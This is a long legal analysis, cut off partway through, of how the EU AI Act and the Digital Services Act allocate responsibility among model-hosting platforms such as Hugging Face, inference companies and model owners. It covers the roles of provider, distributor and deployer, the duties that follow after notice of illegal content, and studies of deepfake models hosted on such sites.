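# Responsibility of model-hosting platforms and inference providers for AI outputs under the EU AI Act

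## What a hosting platform does and the roles the AI Act recognises

A model-hosting platform is an online service that stores artificial intelligence models made by other people and often runs them. The best known is Hugging Face. The model owner, the person or organisation publishing a model, uploads its weights (the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model) and writes a page describing it. Other people can then download the weights, try the model in a browser, build an app around it or pay for a server to run it on. Inference means running a trained model on an input to get an output.

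The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It assigns duties by role. For example, the company that brings an image generator to market must ensure that software can detect its pictures as artificial, while a business that uses the generator to publish a deepfake must label it. The Act does not create a role for hosting platforms. Article 3(8) defines an "operator" as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. A platform has duties as an operator only where something it does fits one of those roles. It may do several things with the same model, so it can fit a role in one part of its site and not in another.

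### Five services and who controls them

Hugging Face offers five services that raise the question of responsibility for AI outputs in different ways. It can shut off each service in some way, because it runs the site, the routing or the machines. Its control otherwise varies a good deal from one service to another.

| Service | Who picks the model | Whose computers run it | Whose name the visitor sees | Who can change the model | Who can switch it off |
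|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage and download | The owner uploads it; the downloader chooses it | The downloader's | The owner's, on the platform's site | The owner, on the page; the downloader, in a private copy | The owner or the platform, for the page but not for copies |
| Demo widget | An inference company, from what owners have published | The inference company's | The owner's and the platform's | The owner, for the published files; the inference company, for the copy it runs | The inference company or the platform |
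| Community app | The app's builder | The platform's, unless the app calls a model elsewhere | The builder's, usually with the platform's | The builder, by editing the app | The builder or the platform |
| Serverless inference | The inference company decides what to offer; the customer picks from that | The inference company's | The customer sees the owner's and the platform's; the customer's own users may see neither | The inference company, for the copy it runs | The inference company; the platform can stop routing |
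| Dedicated server | The customer | A cloud company's, under the platform's management | The customer's | The customer | The customer or the platform |

Hugging Face's *About Inference Endpoints* lists three things a model in production needs: the weights, an "inference engine" (the software that loads the weights and computes with them), and machines that receive requests and stay running. A platform that only stores models supplies just the weights, which it keeps in a repository, a folder that records every version. The downloader has to find the engine and the machines. The model's owner can publish a new version at any time, but neither the owner nor the platform can change or delete copies that people have already downloaded.

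A demo widget is a box on the model's page where a visitor can type a prompt or upload a file and get the model's answer in the browser. The owner does not install it. According to Hugging Face's *Widgets*, the box appears only when at least one inference company, a business that runs models on its servers for paying customers, serves the model, and those companies "autonomously choose and control what models they deploy". The owner can influence how the widget is presented. A tag naming the model's task determines whether the page shows a chat box or an image generator, and the owner can override the tag, write the example inputs and, if no company runs the model, post sample outputs. Hugging Face used to let owners hide the widget with a one-line setting, but its current widget instructions do not mention one. The owner may therefore have little say over whether the demo runs.

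In a community app, which Hugging Face calls a Space, a third person, the builder, makes most of the choices. According to Hugging Face's *Spaces Overview*, the builder picks one of three software kits, writes the code, decides who may see the app, and chooses hardware that ranges from a free machine with two processor cores to one with eight graphics chips at $23.50 an hour. Hugging Face's servers rebuild and restart the app each time the builder changes the code. The model may belong to somebody else, and it can run on another company's servers, which the app calls using an access key the builder has stored. By default, the app's web address combines the builder's user name, the app's name and the ending "hf.space". A builder can also serve the app from a separate domain, and on a paid plan can hide the source code while leaving the app open to the public, so a visitor may not know that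 Hugging Face is involved. Free apps go to sleep when nobody uses them. The builder can also pause an app, which then stays off until the builder restarts it. Other users can duplicate a public Space into their own accounts, and pausing the original does not stop those copies.

Serverless inference lets developers send software requests to a running model on servers that someone else manages. Hugging Face sells it as "Inference Providers", a trade term that gives nobody the legal status of a provider. Hugging Face's *Inference Providers* lists 18 services, including Cerebras, Groq, Together and Hugging Face's own HF Inference. A developer sends a request to Hugging Face's router with a Hugging Face access token. The router forwards it to the fastest company that serves the model, unless the developer has asked for the cheapest or named a particular one. If the choice is automatic and the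 company is down, the request goes to another. Hugging Face then bills the developer without a markup. According to Hugging Face's *Inference Providers documentation*, developers who already have an account with an inference company can use their own key from that company instead. Hugging Face's *Security & Compliance* states that the platform does not store the bodies of requests or responses, which contain the prompts and outputs, when it routes them. The widgets on model pages run on the same infrastructure.

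With a dedicated server, by contrast, the customer rents capacity for one model and chooses the model, the engine and the hardware. Hugging Face downloads the weights, packs them with the engine into a container (a sealed bundle of software), and starts, monitors and scales it. The machines belong to Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Customers cannot access the machine that runs their endpoint, according to Hugging Face's *FAQs*, but they can deploy any repository on the site and write their own handling code where Hugging Face does not support the model type. They can also pause, resume or delete the endpoint with a software command, according to HexDocs' *HuggingfaceClient.Hub.InferenceEndpoints*. Hugging Face therefore does nearly all the technical work but makes hardly any of the choices, which complicates any legal test that equates running a model with being in charge of it.

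### Provider, distributor and the two ways onto the market

The Act's definitions stand in Article 3. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the July 2026 regulation that amended the Act and moved several of its deadlines, left the ones that matter here alone, as appears from the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the whole regulation. The definition of "provider" is one long sentence that combines four conditions:

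1. There is a natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body.
2. It develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed.
3. It places the system or model on the market, or puts the system into service.
4. It does so under its own name or trademark.

Price is irrelevant, so a free service can have a provider. The second condition covers a company that commissions a system from a contractor as well as one that writes the code itself. On the ordinary meaning of the words, a platform that only receives a finished model from an unrelated third party has neither developed it nor had it developed. This is less clear if the platform adds something of its own.

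The fourth condition is grammatically ambiguous. The phrase "under its own name or trademark" follows both placing on the market and putting into service, and could qualify both or only the second. If it qualifies only the second, a company that developed a system and placed it on the market would be its provider whatever name the system bore. The European Commission's usage fits the reading that it qualifies both. The first example of a provider in its guidelines on Article 50, on transparency, is a company that offers a chatbot or image generator on the Union market under its own name.

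Those guidelines are the most detailed official account of the roles. The European Commission approved their content in draft on 20 July 2026, in its *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), and the final version appeared in the Official Journal on 12 November 2026 as C/2026/6005. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the Commission states in paragraph 5 of the July text.

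The market terms in the third condition build on one another. "Making available on the market" means supplying a system or a general-purpose model for distribution or use in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. "Placing on the market" is the first such supply. "Putting into service" applies only to systems and means supplying a system for first use in the Union for its intended purpose, either directly to the deployer or for the supplier's own use. The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

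The word "first" distinguishes the provider from those further down the supply chain. A distributor is anyone in that chain, other than the provider or the importer, who makes an AI system available on the Union market. An importer is a person in the Union who places on the market an AI system bearing the name or trademark of someone outside the Union. Both definitions refer to AI systems but not to general-purpose models, and this omission matters a great deal to a service that mainly hosts model files.

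The Act can apply to companies based outside the Union. Article 2(1) covers providers anywhere in the world who place systems or models on the Union market, deployers in the Union, and providers and deployers elsewhere when people use the system's output in the Union. Under the Commission's reading of the last rule, incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use should not by itself bring in a foreign provider whose system is not on the Union market. That limit does not help an American inference company that sells to European customers. Article 2(5) leaves intact the Digital Services Act's rules on when a host is liable for what its users upload.

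### Where a model ends and a system begins

Most of these definitions depend on the term "AI system", but a hosting platform mainly hosts models. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions. The Act defines general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be integrated into many kinds of application, but it does not define AI models in general. It directly imposes duties only in relation to general-purpose models.

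Under Recital 97 of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, a model is an essential component of an AI system but is not a system on its own. It becomes one when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The recital also lists ways a general-purpose model can reach the market, including direct download and an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another.

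Article 50 covers systems and does not explicitly apply to general-purpose models, as the European Commission confirms in paragraph 27. Under paragraph 24, someone who releases an open-source model that is not itself a system, in whole or in part, has no transparency duties under that article, though the Commission encourages them to build in ways of marking outputs. A platform can therefore host a model's weights as a file without any Article 50 duty attaching to them, but a duty can arise when somebody adds an interface and offers the result to the public. Whoever does that may count as the provider, whether or not they helped train the model.

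Scholars have found the line between AI models and AI systems hard to apply. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) traces the difficulty to the sources that lawmakers borrowed from. The review covered more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and 37 academic papers, selected from 896. It found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, and 43 of AI models. Many of the model definitions described a model only by its relation to a system, or defined a special type of model without defining the general term. Most of the regulatory and standards definitions came from a few texts, chiefly those of the OECD, whose AI principles many governments have copied. According to the paper, later revisions of the OECD texts made the confusion worse.

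A working AI product has many parts besides the model's weights, including hidden instructions that precede the user's prompt, filters that block certain outputs, small add-on files that adjust the weights, and databases from which the model retrieves information. This makes it hard for a regulator who finds a harmful output to decide which part produced it and who supplied that part. Sun and colleagues cite a Chinese case, AlienChat, in which a court convicted the developers of a chat application of producing obscene material. The court faulted the developers rather than the maker of the underlying model because it found that components they had added led the model to produce the material.

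Researchers have proposed a working definition for today's neural networks. A model is its trained parameters and its architecture (the arrangement of calculations that use those parameters). A system is the model plus other components, including an interface for processing inputs and outputs. This definition is close to Recital 97 and is enough to classify the easy cases, such as a weights file in a repository (a model) and a chat app (a system).

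Until a court or the Commission addresses the point, a company that offers serverless inference cannot be sure whether it supplies a model or a system. Recital 97 names an API as one of the ways of placing a *model* on the market, which suggests that a company selling access by API may be supplying only a model. Yet a server that accepts text, prepares it for the model and turns the resulting numbers back into text looks very like an interface for inputs and outputs, which would point towards a system on the researchers' definition. The recital refers to a *user* interface, and a program's request does not come through one, so the company may still be supplying only a model. But the recital gives the user interface only as an example of the further components that turn a model into a system, and the inference engine is also a further component.

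### Using a system under one's authority

The other main role is the deployer, which Article 3(4) defines as any person or body that uses an AI system "under its authority", except in the course of a personal non-professional activity. With hosted models, several parties could claim or disclaim that authority. For example, when a visitor types a prompt into a widget, the inference company's machine computes the answer and the platform displays it.

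In paragraph 12 of the guidelines, the European Commission interprets authority as taking responsibility for the decision to deploy the system and for how it is actually used, including its outputs. The deployer does not need technical control over the system's operation, as long as it decides how and for what purposes to use the system. Under this reading, a recruitment firm that rents a dedicated server to run a chatbot is a deployer because it chose the model, decided what the chatbot is for and can shut it down, even though it cannot access the machine itself. If the firm also built the chatbot and put it into service under its own name, it is the provider too, since the Commission accepts that one company can hold both roles.

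The Commission does not state in paragraph 12 that a company with technical control but no say over purposes falls outside the deployer role. Still, a business that runs servers for someone else's purposes appears to take neither of the two decisions that the Commission treats as authority. The examples in paragraph 14 point the same way. Employees who operate a system on their employer's instructions are not separate deployers, and a company remains the deployer when contractors operate the system under its responsibility and control. A company that commissions an advertisement and lets the agency decide whether and how to use AI is not a deployer. In each example, the role depends on who decides about the use. The comparison with a hosting platform is imperfect, because a platform sets its own terms for many customers and does not take instructions from any of them as a contractor would.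 The guidelines also concern only Article 50, though it would be odd to give the single definition in Article 3 a different meaning elsewhere in the Act.

A visitor who plays with a demo at home is not a deployer, because the definition excludes personal non-professional use. Article 2(10) separately lifts deployers' obligations from natural persons engaged in a purely personal, non-professional activity. The Commission's examples suggest a broad exclusion, since they include a student who has AI write homework and a private individual who posts deepfakes on social media. The exclusion does not apply when the person regularly gains an economic benefit or acts for a business, so it does not cover a designer who tries the same demo for a client's campaign. Providers keep their own obligations even when the user is exempt. If someone uses an image generator for a personal Christmas card, the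 generator's provider must still mark the picture so that software can detect that it is AI-generated. A demo used only by private people may therefore have no deployer among its visitors, but it may still have a provider.

### Timetable and enforcement

The Act took effect in stages, and the Digital Omnibus moved several of them. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke published, the dates that matter to platforms and model owners are these:

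- 2 February 2025: the definitions and the original list of prohibited practices.
- 2 August 2025: the duties of providers of general-purpose models. Providers of models that were on the market before that day have until 2 August 2027 to comply.
- 2 August 2026: most of the remaining rules, including the transparency duties of Article 50 and the power to fine providers of general-purpose models.
- 2 December 2026: the new ban on AI systems that make sexual images without consent. On the same day the grace period for machine-readable marking ended for generative systems that had been on the market before 2 August.
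- 2 December 2027: the rules for high-risk systems in the areas that Annex III lists, such as education and critical infrastructure. This is 16 months later than the original date.
- 2 August 2028: the rules for high-risk systems connected with regulated products, such as lifts, toys and medical devices, a year later than first planned.

The grace period covered only the marking of generated content. If a chatbot also made pictures, its provider had to ensure from 2 August that people were told they were dealing with a machine, even if the provider had until December to mark the pictures.

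Which authority enforces the Act depends on whether the product is a model or a system and, for a system, on who built it. The Commission, acting through its AI Office, enforces the duties on general-purpose models. Each member state's designated market surveillance authorities normally enforce the rules on AI systems, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them. The Omnibus created two large exceptions. Under the new Article 75(1), the AI Office alone supervises a system built on a general-purpose model when the same provider or corporate group developed both, except for certain regulated products and some sensitive uses such as law enforcement. It also has sole supervision of systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act. Its exclusive power covers deployers only when they are also the provider or belong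 to the provider's group.

A laboratory that trains a general-purpose model and offers its own chatbot answers to the AI Office for both. If a small company downloads the same model and builds it into an app, a national authority supervises the app, while the AI Office still supervises the laboratory's compliance with its duties for the model. A national authority would also supervise a demo running other people's models if the hosting platform counted as its provider, unless the demo was part of a designated very large platform. The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms.

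## Storing model files: is the platform a distributor?

A platform that only stores models lets owners upload weights and other people download them, but never runs the models. Under the wording of the AI Act, it is very probably neither the provider nor the deployer of those models. It is not a distributor of bare weights either, because that role covers only AI systems. It may be a distributor of the complete systems that some users keep in their repositories, but a distributor's specific duties concern only high-risk systems and do not apply until December 2027. For now, the platform's main obligations come from the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires a host to deal with illegal material once it knows about it.

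### Provider, deployer and importer

A platform that stores a finished file for an unrelated owner does not meet the development condition for being a provider. Who first supplies the model on the Union market is less clear. If an owner releases a model only on Hugging Face, the first person in the EU to obtain it downloads it from Hugging Face's servers, so a regulator could argue that the platform supplied it first.

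In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) think a platform would not be the provider of a general-purpose model on this basis, at least where people can also get the model elsewhere. They add that a platform that mainly distributes models probably could not fulfil many of a provider's obligations. The point about availability elsewhere does not cover a model hosted on only one platform, but the development condition does, because it excludes the platform however many channels the owner uses.

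The platform is not a deployer either, because storing a file is not using an AI system and the platform does not decide what downloaders do with their copies. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, also concluded that the Act would not treat these marketplaces as developers of models or as "users", the term for deployers in the European Commission's 2021 proposal.

Hosting weights alone cannot make a platform an importer, because that role also exists only for systems. Hosting a complete system again raises the question of who supplies it first. The remaining roles do not fit, because an authorised representative needs a written mandate from the provider, and a product manufacturer sells an AI system together with its own product.

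### Why "distributor" fits badly

A model repository appears to be a distributor, since it passes on other people's products. Hugging Face provides much of its storage for free, but as part of a business that sells computing power and paid plans, so the supply is still commercial. A platform could argue that the model's owner supplies the model and only uses the platform to do so, and the Act does not settle that point.

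The definition of distributor leaves out models, which is the bigger obstacle to treating a platform as one. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke published, the definitions of provider, authorised representative, "placing on the market" and "making available on the market" all include general-purpose models alongside AI systems. A court would need a strong reason to read models into the definition of distributor when the definitions around it list them separately.

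The Act's history may explain the difference. Meyers and colleagues recount that lawmakers originally built the Act around AI systems and added separate rules for general-purpose models when products such as ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations. Lawmakers may have decided that models needed no distributors, or they may simply have left an older definition unchanged. In either case, Meyers and colleagues see a difficulty in calling platforms distributors, because the distributor's role mostly concerns systems and platforms generally offer models.

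However, some repositories contain complete systems. In 2019 a developer released DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, and withdrew it after an outcry. Others then worked out how its model functioned and posted the model on GitHub, a site for sharing software, without the original user interface. Under the distinction in Recital 97, the app was an AI system but the model alone was not. If the Act had applied at the time, GitHub could have been a distributor only of the app.

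Article 2(12) narrows the category further by exempting systems released under open-source licences, unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 (prohibited practices) or Article 50 (transparency). Many of the small programs in public repositories are therefore outside the Act.

Where the distributor label does fit, it brings few duties. Article 24 applies only to high-risk systems. Before making one available, a distributor must:

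- check that it bears the CE marking, by which the provider indicates that it conforms to EU rules;
- check that it comes with the EU declaration of conformity and instructions for use;
- check that the provider and any importer have met certain obligations of their own;
- hold the system back if there is reason to think that it does not conform.

If the distributor discovers a problem later, it must correct, withdraw or recall the system, or ensure that someone else does. It must also warn the provider or importer and the authorities about serious risks, and give the authorities documents on request.

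Suppose someone uploads a complete program for marking school examinations, a use the Act classes as high-risk. From December 2027, a platform that counted as its distributor would have to check for the CE marking before letting anyone in the Union download it. It would have no such duty for an ordinary chatbot or image generator. Article 50 covers those products, but its duties, including marking and labelling, fall on providers and deployers rather than distributors.

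Article 25(4) might also reach a platform indirectly. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with any third party that supplies a model, tool or component for it, setting out the information and help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of open-source components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if the model is open. Meyers and colleagues concluded that the article does not necessarily cover platforms through which others supply such components. That seems the better reading, because the model's owner has the information a high-risk provider needs, such as how the model was trained and where it fails. A platform that signed an agreement with every downloader would have little information or help to give them.

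### The conflict with the law on user uploads

Gorwa and Veale raised a more basic objection, that extending the distributor label to online marketplaces would cause a "head-on collision" with the law on content that users upload. They submitted their article in November 2023, before the Act was final, and they cite the Commission's 2021 proposal when discussing distributors. Distributors' duties were in Article 27 of that proposal and are now in Article 24 of the Act.

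Under product law, a distributor is expected to check a product before passing it on, but the law on online intermediaries allows a host to accept uploads without looking at them. The host is liable only if it learns that something is illegal and fails to act. This protection covers products as well as words and pictures, as Gorwa and Veale point out, citing a Court of Justice case about goods on eBay. Checking models in advance would also be a heavy burden, since Hugging Face already hosted more than 300,000 model repositories in August 2023.

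The conflict is narrow in the Act as adopted. A distributor's duty to check covers only complete, high-risk systems and does not yet apply. Article 2(5) also preserves the liability rules in Chapter II of the DSA, so a host keeps its protection under those rules when a user uploads something illegal, however the AI Act classifies the host.

Article 2(5) does not settle whether an authority could fine a platform for failing to look for a CE marking. The platform could claim that it was being punished for a user's upload, and the authority could reply that the fine was for the platform's own omission. The platform would have the better argument if the authority expected it to inspect every upload for high-risk systems, because Chapter II of the Digital Services Act also forbids general obligations to monitor what users store. Its argument would be weaker if someone had already told it that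 a particular program was high-risk and lacked the marking.

### Liability after notice

Gorwa and Veale draw on the regulation and the case law to explain the DSA's exemption for hosts. A host is not liable for a user's illegal content as long as it has no "actual knowledge or awareness" of it. Knowing in general that the site contains such content does not end the exemption. A host can gain specific knowledge through its own detection systems, or from a notice precise enough for a diligent business to find the material and assess it. It must then remove the material promptly or it may become liable.

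The Court of Justice has also held that a host should not have to make a detailed legal or factual examination of every upload. The illegality must be apparent from the notice. This spares platforms from having to act as judges and protects users whose uploads would otherwise be deleted after any complaint.

The DSA also requires hosts to run a notice-and-action system, through which anyone can report content they think is illegal. This duty is not in the liability chapter that Article 2(5) of the AI Act mentions, and it applies to a model-hosting platform like any other host. A message would very probably give the platform specific knowledge if it included a repository's address and showed that a short prompt made the model reproduce a private photograph of the sender, but a complaint that a site "is full of deepfake models" probably would not.

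The DSA's heaviest duties apply only to very large platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. GitHub reported 11 to 12 million in August 2023. Hugging Face had published no comparable number when Gorwa and Veale wrote, but they thought it was probably well below the threshold, since its site received about 18 million visits a month worldwide. They saw this as a weakness in the law, because a few developers can download a model and build it into products used by many people who never visit the site.

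### Can a model file be illegal content?

A host must act only against illegal content, so its duties depend largely on whether model weights can be illegal content. Article 3(h) of the DSA defines the term broadly, as any information that breaches EU law or the law of a member state, either in itself or in relation to an activity. Weights are information, and the definition does not require that a person be able to read them. But the DSA does not itself make anything illegal. Another law has to prohibit the file, so it may be illegal in one member state but not in another.

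The easiest case is a model that has memorised its training data. Researchers have shown that GPT-J, an open language model, memorised at least 1% of its training text. Gorwa and Veale compare such a model to a compressed file. Putting an illegal photograph in a zip archive does not make it legal to host. They argue that if a simple prompt makes a model reproduce an illegal image or a copyrighted text, storing the model amounts to storing the image or text, and the host may be liable if it ignores a valid notice. The comparison is persuasive for exact copies that are easy to extract, but less so as the prompt grows longer and more contrived, and Gorwa and Veale do not say where the limit lies.

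Often, though, a model does not store a copy of anything. It may imitate an artist's style, or combine scattered facts into a biography of a private person. Copyright law has no general rule on imitating a style. European data protection law may apply to the biography, since it covers information about an identifiable person even if the information is wrong. A host that receives a complaint about either can seldom tell from the notice alone whether the model is illegal.

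A model may also be able to produce illegal material without containing any, and some laws treat such a tool like the material it produces. British law on child abuse images, for instance, covers data that a person can convert into an indecent "pseudo-photograph", and Gorwa and Veale believe that some image generators would meet that definition. This is not EU law, but it shows that a legislature can make a model file illegal to possess or share.

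For other tools the question is open. Gorwa and Veale ask when a model becomes legally equivalent to an image it could produce. It could be when someone packages the model with the necessary prompt, when the prompt becomes publicly known, or as soon as the model can produce the image. The last answer would make most capable image generators illegal. Article 5 of the AI Act does not settle the question for model weights alone, because it bans certain practices with AI *systems*. Since 2 December, the ban has included supplying systems that make sexual images without consent.

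### How platforms have decided in practice

With so little law to apply, platforms have relied mainly on their own rules, often written after a scandal. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained GPT-J on a dataset of more than 130 million posts from a far-right discussion board on 4chan. He let the chatbot, GPT-4chan, post there more than 30,000 times, and uploaded the model to Hugging Face, which had no content policy for such a case. Three days later Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the model but offered to keep it online if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the demo and the one-click deployment feature. The staff later blocked access entirely, explaining that they could find no licence or access control that would limit the model to research.

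Hugging Face published a content policy that August, with clear rules for comments but none for models. In June 2023 it replaced this with a single list of restricted content for everything on the site. Gorwa and Veale found that the list mixed several standards. Some entries concerned what the creator designed a model to do, others what people had done with it, and others whatever it "promotes". They distinguish three grounds on which a platform might remove a tool: its intended use, misuse the platform knows about, and misuse that is likely given the tool's abilities. A platform can judge the first fairly easily from a model's name and description. To judge the others, it needs evidence from outside the site or must be able to predict what people will do.

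Hugging Face also enforces the licences that owners attach to their models, sometimes with odd results. In 2023 it removed a model that apparently generated singing in the voice of the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. It said the licence of an underlying project prohibited religious and political uses. The platform first hid the details of the removal request, then said after press reports that it came from the rightsholder. Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether there had been official pressure. The model might well have been lawful satire in Europe. In 2021 GitHub had received a similar request from China, based on Chinese law, and apparently refused to remove the material worldwide.

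GitHub's experience shows how hard it is to judge software by what it can do. In 2020 it took down *youtube-dl*, a program for downloading videos, after the American recording industry complained, then restored it on legal advice and set up a $1 million fund to defend developers. In 2021 it removed code that demonstrated a security flaw in Microsoft's email software, which angered security researchers, who routinely publish such code. GitHub responded with a narrower policy against using its servers in active attacks. It quickly removed copies of DeepNude in 2019, but several copies were still on the site in autumn 2023.

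Civitai, a marketplace for image-generation models, began in late 2022 with almost no moderation. When users asked about its legal responsibilities, its staff answered that "none of us are lawyers". In mid-2023 it banned sexual depictions of real people. But it sent a model's images for human review only if the uploader had labelled the model as representing a real person or a minor, so people with bad intentions could avoid review by omitting the label. When an artist objected to a model that copied his style, Civitai's staff responded by holding a contest for the best imitation.

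None of these decisions involved a finding that a file was illegal content under EU law, so they show more about the platforms' discretion than about their legal duties.

### The scale of the problem

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) provide the best measurements of what such platforms store. To find models that generate pictures of identifiable people, they first collected every model on Civitai tagged "Celebrity". There were 34,439, with about 14.9 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Four-fifths were LoRAs, small add-on files that adapt an existing image generator to a new subject. According to tutorials and model descriptions, making one takes as few as 20 photographs, about 15 minutes and a good home computer.

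They then examined two popular families of image generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on both platforms. After excluding rarely downloaded models, they judged 15,349 variants by hand from their names and descriptions:

| Platform | Variants examined | Deepfake variants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 5,158 | 197 | 4% |
| Civitai | 10,191 | 1,884 | 18% |

About 96% of the deepfake variants depicted women. The comparison between the platforms is rough, because the Civitai sample contained only LoRAs and the researchers used different download thresholds for the two sites. For ethical reasons, they did not run the models, so they could not confirm what the models produced. The larger count depends on uploaders' tags and omits anything shared privately. The figures are still strong evidence that tools for imitating real people were easy to find, but weaker evidence of how many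 people used them to make sexual images, since only 14.5% of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy" and far fewer had an explicit tag such as "nude".

Most of these files probably broke the platforms' rules or at least their spirit. Hugging Face prohibits content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents, and Hawkins and colleagues found no mention of consent on any of the model pages they studied. Civitai's rules were looser. They dealt mainly with the pictures visible on the site, so a model could comply as long as its sample images were decent. But Civitai did act in advance against models for making child abuse images, and reported blocking 400 attempts to upload them. The study found no models designed to make photorealistic pictures of minors. Platforms can evidently screen uploads when the law is clear and they make it a priority.

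Uploading was also concentrated. Of the 2,804 accounts that had posted celebrity models on Civitai, one had posted 975 models. Hawkins and colleagues suggest banning such users, which would take less work than reviewing files one by one.

Hugging Face's handling of deepfake models in 2025 shows how removal after notice works at this scale. After Civitai banned such models that year, users copied many of them to Hugging Face. That July, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* described dozens of explicitly named models for making pornographic images of female celebrities, and one that imitated a teenage-looking actress. A Hugging Face spokesperson asked for specific reports, and the journalists sent the web addresses. The company removed only some of the models and did not ban the most active uploaders.

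A list of addresses is the kind of precise notice the DSA's test calls for, but Hugging Face did not necessarily break the DSA by leaving some files online. The models violated its content policy, but Transformer noted that neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had explicitly banned the distribution of such tools, and Transformer did not examine EU law. If no law prohibited the files, the notice gave Hugging Face a reason to enforce its own terms but did not put its exemption at risk.

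### Orders to remove a system

Public authorities have stronger powers than people who send notices. Article 74(1) of the AI Act extends the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation, which governs checks on products, to AI systems. Under Article 79, a national authority may evaluate a system that appears to endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. If it finds that the system breaks the Act, it must require "the relevant operator" to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. Withdrawal means preventing further supply, which for a repository would presumably mean blocking downloads. If the operator fails to act, the authority must itself restrict or withdraw the system.

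Whether a platform is a distributor matters more under Article 79 than under Article 24. An order under Article 79 can follow a breach of the prohibitions or the transparency rules, even if the system is not high-risk. Because a distributor is an operator, a platform could have no obligations under Article 24 for a complete image generator in one of its repositories and still be ordered to take it down.

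An authority may not need to classify a platform as a distributor to have a model removed. According to Gorwa and Veale, the Market Surveillance Regulation already lets authorities order takedowns and obliges online intermediaries to cooperate in reducing harm. A platform may therefore have to help stop a dangerous product even if it was not responsible for checking it. The DSA exemption does not block such an order, because it protects a host from liability for what users upload but not from having to remove it.

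The power does not cover bare weights, because Article 74(1) treats AI systems as products but does not mention models. The Commission supervises general-purpose models, but the duties it enforces fall on the model's provider, usually the owner who published it. An authority would need a different legal basis, such as copyright or criminal law, to make a platform delete some other weights file.

Deletion also has limited effect once a model is popular. When Civitai tightened its rules in 2023, one user described spending an hour downloading celebrity models in case they disappeared. In 2024 Civitai introduced Vault, a private storage feature, and advertised that customers would keep their favourite models even after the site deleted them.

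### Whether platforms need a role of their own

Meyers and colleagues consider the Act's omission of platforms a design flaw. The Act is written for a chain in which a model's maker deals directly with a system's maker, who deals with a deployer, but many models reach their users through large catalogues. When the paper appeared, Google's Model Garden offered over 130 models, Microsoft's Azure catalogue over 1,700, and Hugging Face many more. The companies running these catalogues could pass on news of serious incidents, security flaws and corrected versions, because they are in contact with both model owners and users. Two catalogue operators, Amazon and Microsoft, supported the project, though CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for the content.

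The paper suggests that a platform's role should depend partly on how far it supervises or selects its models, and that it would be "strange" to treat a pure repository such as Hugging Face like a commercial platform. The principle is sensible, but Hugging Face is a poor example because it is a pure repository only for the files it stores and does not run. The paper describes it as lacking the computing infrastructure of its rivals, yet the company also runs apps, routes requests to other companies' servers and rents out dedicated machines.

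Researchers also disagree about the remedy. Gorwa and Veale suggested rules written specifically for model marketplaces, covering complaints, fair procedure and transparency. Meyers and colleagues prefer general principles of cooperation for everyone in the chain, because they argue that fixed roles soon become outdated. A platform would know more clearly what to do with a complaint about a file if it had specific rules to follow. General principles would adapt better to services that combine storage with other functions, but they would also make it easier for a platform to argue that a given task was somebody else's.

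Lawmakers have so far adopted neither approach. The Digital Omnibus, which became law about eight months after the CERRE paper, did not change the definitions of distributor and operator. A platform that merely stores a model and learns of a dangerous flaw in it still has no duty under the AI Act to warn the people who have downloaded it.

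## A developer who publishes an open model: the duties that stay with the owner

A developer who uploads a general-purpose AI model to a repository run by somebody else is the model's provider, according to an example in paragraph 51 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). In paragraph 53, the Commission treats the first upload to a public repository, for direct download in the Union, as placing the model on the market. This weakens the argument that the platform supplies the model first because its servers send out the file, since the Commission counts the developer's upload as the first supply.

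Like the guidelines on Article 50, these are not binding, and the Commission says each case needs its own assessment. They still matter because the Commission intends to base its enforcement on them.

A four-person start-up in Toronto, for example, might train a language model from scratch and upload the weights to Hugging Face under its own name, with a licence that lets anyone use, change and share them. The Act can apply even though the start-up has no office in the Union, because people there can download the model. If the four were instead the core of a loose online collaboration, the provider would usually be whoever coordinated the project, or possibly the collaboration itself.

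Hobbyists may escape these duties because the Act's market terms require a commercial activity. The Commission does not explain when a free upload by people with nothing to sell counts as one. A footnote may support the hobbyists' case: when the Commission set its threshold for general-purpose models, it disregarded models that non-commercial groups had trained purely for research, because it thought them unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. The Toronto start-up could hardly rely on this if it published the model to attract customers.

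### Estimating whether a model is general-purpose

The Act requires a general-purpose model to display "significant generality" and be able to perform a wide range of tasks, but it doesn't say how to measure either. The Commission therefore uses a rough test. The model must have been trained using more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single calculations, such as an addition or a multiplication), and it must be able to generate language (including speech and computer code) or generate images or video from text. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update on the Digital Omnibus, still gives 10²³ as the figure.

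For large language models of the usual design, the Commission accepts a standard estimate:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

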